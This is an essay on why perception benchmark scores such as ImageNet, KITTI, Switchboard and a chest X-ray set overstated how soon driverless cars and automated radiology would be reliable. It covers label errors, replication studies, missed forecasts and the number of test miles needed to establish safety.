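# Why progress on perception benchmarks failed to predict when AI would be reliable in use

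## The argument from benchmark scores to deployment dates

Between about 2012 and 2018, machine-learning systems caught up with people on the standard tests of image and speech recognition. Many observers concluded that driverless cars and automated radiology were only a few years away. Reliable systems came much later, usually for narrower jobs than these observers had predicted, and for some jobs they still don't exist.

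A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In a perception benchmark, the cases are photographs, sound recordings or sensor readings, and the system has to report what is in them. Teams train their systems on one batch of cases whose answers they can see, and the systems are scored on another batch they have not trained on. Most of the discussion here concerns four perception benchmarks: ImageNet for photographs, KITTI for street scenes, Switchboard for telephone speech, and a large set of chest X-rays.

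### How the four benchmarks work

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest, held on part of the collection, that produced the scores people quote. The system is given a photograph from Flickr or a search engine and returns up to five names from a list of 1,000 categories, which includes "strawberry", "restaurant" and 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph has one official label, which paid online workers confirmed by vote. The score, called top-5 error, is the share of the 100,000 test photographs for which none of the system's names matches the label. The system gets five tries because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and it cannot tell which fruit the label refers to. In the early years the organisers also computed a version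 that penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more than confusing two breeds. They dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the simple count.

*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) introduced KITTI, a set of tests based on recordings from a station wagon fitted with cameras and a laser scanner and driven in and around a mid-size city. The recordings total about six hours, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). Of these tests, object detection is the closest to what most people mean by seeing. The system receives a street image and draws boxes around the objects in it, giving each box a type (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a level of confidence. Under the official rules, in KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, a box is correct if it overlaps the annotators' box by at least 70% for cars, or 50% for pedestrians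 and cyclists. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A second box on the same car counts as a false alarm.

KITTI's score, average precision, summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. If a system keeps only the boxes with the highest confidence, nearly all of them are right but it misses many cars. Keeping more boxes finds more cars but also raises more false alarms. Average precision is the share of boxes that are right, averaged over the range from finding a few of the objects to finding all of them. The main ranking ignores objects less than 25 pixels high and objects that are more than partly hidden.

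Switchboard, a speech recognition benchmark in use since the 1990s, is a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers about an assigned topic. The system being tested transcribes the recordings, and a scorer compares its transcript with a reference transcript. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the reference.

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) used 108,948 chest X-rays of 32,717 patients from the archive of one American research hospital. For each X-ray, the system being tested gives a number for each of eight findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. The labels used for scoring come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for disease names and discarded those that a report denied or doubted. When the team tested the software on hand-annotated reports from elsewhere, 90% of the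 findings it extracted were right, but only 66% of the pneumonias were, on a small sample. The score is the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that the system gives a higher number to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

In all four, the test cases normally come from the same source as the training cases. The ImageNet organisers collected their test photographs by the same procedure as their training photographs. Wang and colleagues shuffled their X-rays and set aside 20% for testing. Because they had more than three images per patient on average, such a shuffle can put the same patient's X-rays in both sets unless someone prevents it. Geiger and colleagues kept each driving sequence wholly in training or wholly in testing, but recorded both sets from one car. In speech, the IBM paper *English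 Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) notes that almost all the available training calls were of the Switchboard kind.

Drawing training and test cases at random from one pool is convenient, and it also makes the test error a fair estimate of the error on further draws from that pool. With enough cases, the estimate is also precise. The 2014 ImageNet winner's error of 6.66% had a 99.9% confidence interval of 6.40% to 6.92%. A contest needs that precision to tell first place from second. But the estimate applies only to that pool and guarantees nothing about another hospital's X-rays or another city's streets.

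### Scores after 2012, and what "human parity" meant

The winning errors on ImageNet, from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years to 2014 and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) for the later ones, fell like this:

| Year | Winning top-5 error |
| --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

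The drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto. Earlier entries used hand-designed visual features, whereas AlexNet learned its own from the training photographs. Two years later, almost every team used the same approach. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017. It was close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish systems.

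By then people were using the phrase "human parity" to mean that a system's average score equalled that of the people who took the same test. Who those people were varied a good deal from test to test. For ImageNet, the human score came from essentially one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with 13 example photographs beside every category name. This annotator got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those mistakes came from not considering the right category.

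In February 2015, Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the 5.1% figure. (The textbook credits ResNet, which won later that year.) The Microsoft researchers warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The error rate also varied widely by category and was zero in 113 categories but 49% on letter openers.

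In speech recognition, the human comparison was with professional transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that they got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard, against 5.8% for Microsoft's system. The IBM paper soon disputed the human figure. KITTI has no human score. The closest substitute is a note in its rules that people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hardest grade, so a system can find at most 98% of them. On the main car-detection ranking, which uses an easier grade, a 2017 method scores 95.17% and the leader, published in 2025, scores 98.06%.

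Scores on the X-ray benchmark started much lower. Wang and colleagues' best network reached an AUC of 0.81 for an enlarged heart, 0.63 for pneumonia and 0.56 for a mass, the last not much better than chance. They called fully automated reading "a strenuous task". Before the end of the year, a Stanford group claimed that its system, CheXNet, could detect pneumonia at the level of radiologists.

### Terms for performance in use

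A benchmark score is an average over test cases. Someone putting a system to work cares about its reliability, which depends on how often it fails per mile, per patient or per task, and on how bad the failures are. A lift that falls once a year is less reliable than one that sticks between floors once a year, even though both fail equally often.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. An alarm clock with one nine fails about every tenth morning, with two nines three or four times a year, and with three about once in three years. By this count, which ignores how bad the errors are, the ImageNet winners went from well under one nine in 2010 to somewhat under two in 2017.

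A system can do worse in use than on its test because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained and tested on and the cases it meets in use. Performance drops most when the system has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task and stops doing so elsewhere. For example, a pupil might notice that the longest option on one teacher's multiple-choice tests is usually correct, a pattern that won't hold with the next teacher.

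There is also the long tail, a very large number of rare situations that together make up a share of use too large to ignore. Most of what reaches a lost-property office is umbrellas, phones and gloves. The staff may see only one wedding dress or one urn of ashes in their careers, but something equally unusual turns up every month.

Operators can work around an unreliable system by restricting its operating domain, the conditions (places, weather, patients, requests) in which they allow it to work. A ferry company does this when it cancels sailings above a certain wind speed. Operators can also arrange a fallback, so that when the system has low confidence in its output or fails, a person takes over, the system stops, or someone undoes the action. At a supermarket self-checkout, the fallback is an attendant, and the machine is still worth having if one basket in twenty needs the attendant's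 help.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the step from a test score to a deployment date needs five premises:

1. The score measures the ability it is named after.
2. The test cases resemble those the system will meet in use.
3. Developers can remove the remaining errors at the pace at which the average error fell.
4. Perception is the main obstacle in the whole task.
5. Average human accuracy is enough for use without supervision.

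If all five premises hold, we can predict a deployment date by extending the error curve until it reaches the human error rate, then adding some time for engineering. None of the premises was unreasonable in 2016, but any one of them can fail while the other four hold, so each needs to be tested separately, in the domain that depends on it most.

It was plausible that ImageNet scores measured something like sight in general, because the skill carried over to other tasks. In 2014 the team that won the classification contest also won a detection contest, which required systems to find every object in a cluttered scene and draw a box around it. Networks trained on ImageNet were even a usable starting point for X-rays. Wang and colleagues took four of them, kept the learned features and trained only new final layers. It is hard to see why that would have worked at all if the scores had reflected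 some quirk of web photographs.

Researchers knew that test cases could differ from real ones, and they seemed to be fixing the problem. Geiger and colleagues built KITTI because they thought earlier benchmarks were too simple, and they showed that methods ranked near the top of Middlebury, a laboratory benchmark, did worse than average on KITTI's street scenes. Researchers kept releasing more realistic data, including the X-rays, which came straight from a working hospital's archive. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017), a survey that one of KITTI's creators co-wrote, credited KITTI and a newer street benchmark with helping to close the gap between the laboratory and the real world.

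The table above supports the premise about pace. Between 2010 and 2015 the winning error halved about every 20 months. Better methods seemed to account for much of the improvement. In object detection, Russakovsky and colleagues put the gain from extra training data at roughly one to four points, while one team's improved method added almost six in a year on the same data. There was no obvious reason to expect researchers to run out of ideas. But even if the trend had continued after 2015, the error would have reached one per thousand photographs only around 2024, and progress actually slowed. Over the two years after 2015, the halving time rose to about three years.

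In driving, perception also looked like the main part of the task left to solve. In the slides for a 2012 talk on KITTI, Geiger and colleagues listed path planning and obstacle avoidance under the state of the art, with heavy use of laser scanners and detailed maps, and object detection, tracking and scene understanding as problems for computer vision. Janai and colleagues thought full autonomy in arbitrarily complex surroundings was still decades away, both because perception systems made errors and because a car has to cope with situations nobody can predict. Better scores on a test of drawing boxes around objects do not obviously help with the second problem. Radiology seemed a simpler case, since from the outside the job looks like examining pictures and saying what is in them.

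The argument for using human accuracy as the standard was that society already lets ordinary people drive and ordinary radiologists read scans without anyone checking each decision. A machine that matched them would not get tired or drunk, so on this view parity was, if anything, a cautious standard. Early road results seemed to support this view. By March 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.5 million miles in autonomous mode with 14 collisions, and Google's accident reports blamed other parties for 13 of them. However, a trained test driver was behind the wheel during those miles, ready to take over.

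## What was predicted and what happened

Carmakers set dates for self-driving cars even before any machine matched a person on ImageNet. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), a short review by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, reported that General Motors, Nissan, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz all aimed to release cars with self-driving capabilities by 2020. These cars would probably handle freeways and slow traffic but not city streets at medium speeds, and Google's car, due in 2017 or 2018, would still need a licensed driver at all times. In 2016, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?*, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen went further and predicted driverless cars by 2020 or sooner.

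### Company dates for driverless cars

Predictions from this period often use a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person has to take over on request. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car has no such limits.

The predictions below come from a 2021 Gizmodo Australia retrospective on missed dates and from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), which reprints a journalist's list of Elon Musk's claims about Tesla.

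| Made in | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Wang Jin, Baidu | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Elon Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | "The majority" of Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars "within five years" | Missed |
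| 2016 | Business Insider | Cars that handle every road situation without a driver "debut in 2019" | Missed |
| 2017 | Elon Musk | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | Missed |
| 2017 | Honda | A Level 3 car on the market by 2020 | About three months late |
| 2017 | McKinsey | Level 4 cars "will probably appear" within five years, in limited areas | Met |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | A million Teslas in 2020 so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention" | Missed |

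Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. There were none.

Retrospectives like these tend to collect embarrassing cases, but Brooks has better evidence because he fixed his list in advance. In 2017 he copied industry leaders' predictions from a website that tracked them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he counted 23 predictions, 17 of them already due, and none had come true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he counted 20, 18 of them due, and still none had come true. Brooks is a strict judge, who does not call a car driverless if a remote worker can step in with instructions. But Zimmer's prediction that driverless cars would make the majority of Lyft trips would have failed under a lenient standard too.

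Most of these forecasts were wrong about the form of the technology as well as the date. Wang, Musk and Business Insider predicted cars that people would buy and that could drive more or less anywhere. The first driverless cars to reach the American public were taxis, which a company owns and runs in parts of certain cities with help from remote staff. Honda and McKinsey did better partly because they specified limits. Honda's car kept a person as the fallback. McKinsey expected companies to start in specific places, and warned that validating the systems could take years because the systems had to handle so many uncommon situations.

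Chris Urmson's predictions are harder to score. He led Google's self-driving project and once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he was running a start-up, Aurora, and talking about a slow integration over "30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean that fully general self-driving was decades away. A reader replied with longer quotations, in which Urmson expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by decades of phasing in. The small deployments did arrive on time, but Urmson had also spoken of tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, which was far too many. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs the largest American service, had about 1,800 cars in five cities.

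### A sceptic's predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions of his own and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are the ones that matter most here, all for the United States:

| Event | No earlier than | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks marks it correct |
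| Driverless taxis over a wider area in 10 major cities | 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Brooks called it correct in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, in part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something very close by the end of 2024 |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Correct, but nobody was trying to build one |

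This is a good record, but the format makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens, and is wrong only if the event happens sooner than predicted. In 2022 Brooks himself asked whether he deserved any credit for the freeway lane prediction, and re-marked it as too optimistic.

Brooks arguably got his 2032 taxi prediction wrong. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, and that it had come "8 years earlier than I predicted". He didn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are more restricted than human drivers in where they stop. The objection about remote help is reasonable, since in 2018 the companies were promising cars that didn't need it. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he relaxed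 the condition for his 50-city prediction and let services with remote operators qualify. If the same rule applies to the 2032 prediction, he was about eight years too pessimistic.

The 50-city date itself seems likely to hold. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave a 2% chance that Waymo would operate in 23 or more US metropolitan areas at the end of 2027. The comparison is rough because one metropolitan area can contain several large cities.

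### Experts or promoters?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, lost a series of bets because he was too optimistic about self-driving, but he still doubts that experts in general were too optimistic. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. Everyone disagreed with him, so he made about a dozen similar bets. Some required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He put the probability of reaching 10 cities at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018. When the bets came due, only Phoenix clearly had such a service, and San Francisco was close.

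He had put 10 to 20 hours into learning about the field and an hour or two into the forecast. In hindsight he thinks the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and the regulation were mature enough for deployment, so the date of the tenth city depended on chance events such as the pandemic. One of his main lessons is that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic benchmarks. In 2023 he gave a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years for 10 of the 50 largest cities. That median fell at the start of 2026, when Waymo was in five of them.

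Christiano argues that over-optimism was not general. Almost everyone he tried to bet with thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He thinks the evidence for general over-optimism consists of company valuations, vague headlines and statements by Elon Musk, none of which is a calibrated forecast. Valuations are especially easy to misread, because an investor can sensibly pay $5 billion for a one-in-ten chance at a business worth $50 billion while believing they will probably lose the money.

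His sample was small, and someone looking for people to bet against will mostly meet people who disagree. But he gets some support from a much larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at various jobs. The answer for driving a truck was 2027, about ten years away, while executives were promising driverless cars in two to five years.

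Forecasting sites are another source of predictions, and their users have to give probabilities. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. At the end of 2015, zavaindar (2015) asked users of the site Metaculus *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, and 198 of them together put the probability at 35%. The answer was no. One forecast is almost no evidence about calibration, though 35% does seem high for something only two years away.

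The Wharton School and the forecasting company Good Judgment ran a year-long tournament from July 2017, with nearly 1,600 forecasters and eight questions on autonomous vehicles. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018) report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the crowd leaned optimistic on six of the eight questions during the first half of the forecasting period. It initially gave a 70% chance that General Motors would test an autonomous car in New York City by April 2018, which didn't happen. At one point it gave a 90% chance that there would be fewer than ten autonomous-vehicle accident reports in California in the first half of 2018, and there were 26. In both cases the crowd had changed its mind well before the deadline.

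Its one clear miss on autonomous vehicles was in the opposite direction, with a forecast that was too pessimistic. Forecasters first gave Waymo about a 75% chance of opening a driverless service to the public before July 2018, then lowered it to 15%. In March the organisers resolved the question as yes, counting Waymo's Early Rider programme, a trial for approved passengers. The rules allowed a safety operator in any seat but the driver's. Good Judgment Open, which hosted the question, had ruled in December that the same programme "in its current capacity" did not qualify. The 15% forecast looks sensible under a stricter definition of a public driverless service.

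Later crowd forecasts were cautious. Metaculus users ended at 1% on *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability before the end of 2021?* (tdevassal, 2021), and also at 1% on a question in *Longbets series* (Barnett, 2020) about driverless cars in Las Vegas by May 2024. Both resolved no, although Amazon's Zoox opened its robotaxi service in Las Vegas in September 2025, only 16 months after the deadline. On a 2024 Metaculus question, the median forecast for the number of US states with a driverless Waymo service open to everyone at the start of 2026 was 4.1. Going by Brooks's list of cities, the actual number was four.

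These are too few questions to measure calibration properly, and several of the figures date from just before the deadline, when forecasting is easy. But people who had to give numbers seem to have been somewhat too hopeful in 2016 and 2017 and to have corrected themselves within months. That fits Christiano's account better than that of Brooks, who wrote of "hubris on a mass delusion scale". Some experts were wrong too. Urmson, a leading expert on self-driving, had hoped for 2020. Open Philanthropy quoted two transport researchers who wrote in 2013 that autonomous vehicles "may be commercially available within five years". In radiology, the famous bad forecast came from one of the most distinguished AI researchers.

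### Wrong about the cause

Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto built AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In 2016 he said on stage, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to a trainee doctor's account in The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

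The ten years are now up, and radiologists still read scans. The Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (2025). Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

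A year later he explained the mistake more fully, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that demand for scans is elastic, so hospitals do more of them when reading a scan gets cheaper. He also said that he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

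Elastic demand can explain why hospitals still employ so many radiologists, but not why radiologists still read the scans. Hinton's ignorance of the rest of a radiologist's job undermines his advice to stop training radiologists more than it undermines his forecast. Even if that forecast was only about reading images, as he says, it missed its five-year date, and he now calls it "way early". Whether the software was better than radiologists at reading images depends on how it performed in hospitals.

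The economist John Quiggin had written enthusiastically about self-driving cars, and in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021) he tried to explain his mistake. He had argued for years that information technology was advancing rapidly while transport stood still. When self-driving vehicles succeeded in desert trials, he overcorrected and decided that the progress had finally reached transport, "when in fact only the easiest part of the problem was solved". This is very close to the error of predicting a deployment date from a benchmark result. He also admitted to wishful thinking, since he had never liked driving and was approaching the age at which a self-driving car would be most useful. Several commenters had told him at the time that he was wrong, but he said he tends to defend a position once he has taken it.

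Sceptics also made mistakes about causes. Brooks expected driverless cars to reach the freeways through reserved lanes with special equipment, but the industry had little interest in them. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. This generalised from the failure of one company, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that suspended its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Waymo kept operating, and two years later it was carrying passengers in five cities.

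## What a benchmark score can and cannot show about failure rates

The first of the five premises was that a benchmark score measures the ability it is named after. This only has to be roughly true when choosing between two systems, because both take the same flawed test. Predicting how often a system will fail in use requires a much more exact measurement, and the errors that matter are the last few per cent.

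### Wrong labels

If a system's answer differs from the official label, the scorer counts an error, even when the label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels. Software picked out the cases where a trained classifier's prediction most clearly conflicted with the label, and five online workers reviewed each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found 2,916 wrong labels, or nearly 6%, among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use because the labels of the contest's test images aren't public. The true number was probably higher, since the workers only checked what the software had picked out.

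A group in Prague has since trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images from scratch. Its paper, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder. A third of the images show objects from several of the 1,000 categories, and 3.8% show nothing from any of them.

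Even careful relabelling doesn't settle the correct label for every image. An earlier attempt, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), left 6.3% of the images without any valid label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two sets of corrections and found that they agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right.

Wrong labels also limit the highest possible score. By Volkov and colleagues' count, the original label is wrong on 8.6% of the images that do show one of the 1,000 categories. With one guess per image (top-1 accuracy, which is stricter than the contest's five guesses), a system that never made a mistake could therefore score at most 91.4% on these images. EVA-02, a strong image classifier, scores 91.4% against the corrected labels, where a perfect system would score 100%. Against the original labels it scores 91.3%, which an almost perfect system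 could also get.

EVA-02 does so well on the original labels partly because it repeats the annotators' mistakes. The published figures imply that it matches the incorrect original label on at least 33% of the mislabelled images. Northcutt and colleagues had already noticed this pattern, especially in larger models. On mislabelled images, these models scored higher than smaller ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected ones. Presumably the models had learned the annotators' habits from the training labels. So some of the progress on ImageNet was in predicting which labels annotators would choose, though probably only a small part, because correcting the labels did not change the models' overall ranking.

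Some of the remaining error is noise in the labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 images and looked at the 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images. Only 11% were clear examples of hard images, meaning correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

Many of the mistakes counted by a benchmark are real. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few top models, using a scoring method that accepts several labels per image. The best models were right about 97% of the time by that method. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The models therefore made obvious errors on something like one image in a hundred, which is a lot for a machine that works unsupervised,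 and the score does not separate these errors from the answers wrongly counted as mistakes.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, argue that this confusion does practical harm. Researchers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach 90–95% because they assume the remaining errors come from bad questions, which leaves developers no reason to fix the real errors. To find out how many errors were real, the team cleaned up samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of them tests of language models. They inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected the answer key where it was wrong, and removed questions with no clear answer. They removed 352 of 600 questions about photographs, including one about whether a baby was wearing socks, which nobody could tell from the picture.

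Bad questions caused most of the models' errors on some benchmarks but not on others. They accounted for 77% of errors on SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 48% on the somewhat harder GSM8K and only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. Once the bad questions were removed, almost every leading model of January 2025 still made simple mistakes on almost every test, and the best still got six of the 248 remaining questions about photographs wrong. Some of the failures were concentrated in one kind of question. When asked which of two events in a text happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These models would be useless to someone whose work consisted of such questions, whatever their average score.

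### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores would hold on new images collected in the same way as the originals. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and hired online workers to do nearly the same labeling task as before. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one category and selected the ones that belonged to it. The grids included some original ImageNet images, so the team could measure how often workers selected those too. For each category, the team chose ten new images with a similar spread of votes. After removing wrong labels by hand, they had 10,000 images, now known as ImageNet-V2.

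Every model was less accurate on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When it was allowed five guesses per image, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the best models five years earlier. That 10% error rate was roughly twice the 5.1% that had served as the human score, although the person who set that score never labeled the new images.

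The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Later models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. If researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new ones, so the slope is evidence against that explanation. Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point.

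The way the team picked the images did affect accuracy. They built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, favouring images that more of the workers had selected. In the main version, workers had selected the average image 73% of the time, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. At 85% the drop was 3.2 points, and at 93% accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet their scores differ by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best neural networks since AlexNet.

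Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the main version was harder than its makers had intended. The makers had typically relied on about ten workers' votes per image, which is a noisy measure. An image that eight out of ten workers select may be one that nearly everybody would select, or a doubtful one that scored high by chance. The Flickr pool contained many more doubtful images than ImageNet, whose organisers had filtered theirs years before, so more of the new images had scored too high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the workers selected the originals 85% of the time and the new ones 81%. After the researchers corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

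Most of the drop no longer looks like an inability of the models to handle new photographs, but this doesn't help much with predicting failure rates. The original score still depended on a filter that kept photographs most people could easily match to the label, and the images from a car's camera go through no such filter.

Models have improved a great deal since 2019, and the gap has narrowed. The table compares two networks from Recht and colleagues' test with large general-purpose vision models from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and *DINOv3* (2025). The last column is the error rate on the new images divided by the error rate on the old ones.

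| Model | Original images | New images | Gap in points | Errors multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.29 |
| Best model in the 2019 test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.63 |
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.7% | 6.7 | 1.31 |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 77.9% | 5.6 | 1.34 |
| Perception Encoder, large | 85.4% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 1.36 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 1.60 |

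The newer models do better than the 2019 line predicts. The large Perception Encoder scores 80.2%, while the line predicts 74.6%. Broader training data may be part of the reason, since this model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images from outside ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gave an early hint of this. In its results, a network trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 2.1 points above the level its original score predicted, while others of similar accuracy scored within a point of their predicted levels.

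Larger models narrow the gap in percentage points, but not the ratio of errors, which matters more for reliability. The small Perception Encoder makes 31% more errors on the new images than on the old ones, and the large one makes 36% more. Some of these errors will again come from wrong labels, since Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images are mislabeled. Even so, these results don't suggest that a model's error rate carries over better to new images as it falls.

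A model's rank carries over to new data much better than its error rate does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on a task's usual test strongly predicts accuracy on a shifted version of the same task for photographs, satellite images and wildlife cameras, though the link was weaker for some others, including a set of tissue images. It is less clear that ImageNet can rank models for a different task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as sorting pictures from camera traps. On several tasks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results.

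### How many trials a low failure rate takes

Even if every label were correct and the test images came from exactly the right source, the number of images would limit how low a failure rate the test could establish.

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would make the run even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

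A perfect score on 50,000 test images would therefore show a failure rate below 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000, which is slightly better than 99.99% reliability. Smaller tests show much less. OpenAI's o1 model answered all 273 cleaned SVAMP questions correctly in Vendrow and colleagues' test, which shows only that it fails on fewer than 1.1% of similar questions. ImageNet is limited more by its label errors than by its number of images, because a test with one wrong label in eight cannot confirm an error rate of one in 17,000.

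Driving needs far more nines than that. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as people. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If each mile is a trial, the reliability R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, or 99.9999989%. The confidence C that a developer can claim after n miles without a death is

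C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

For 95% confidence, this gives 275 million miles, the same as the 3/n rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A fleet of 1,800, about the size of Waymo's in August 2025, would take around eight months at the same pace.

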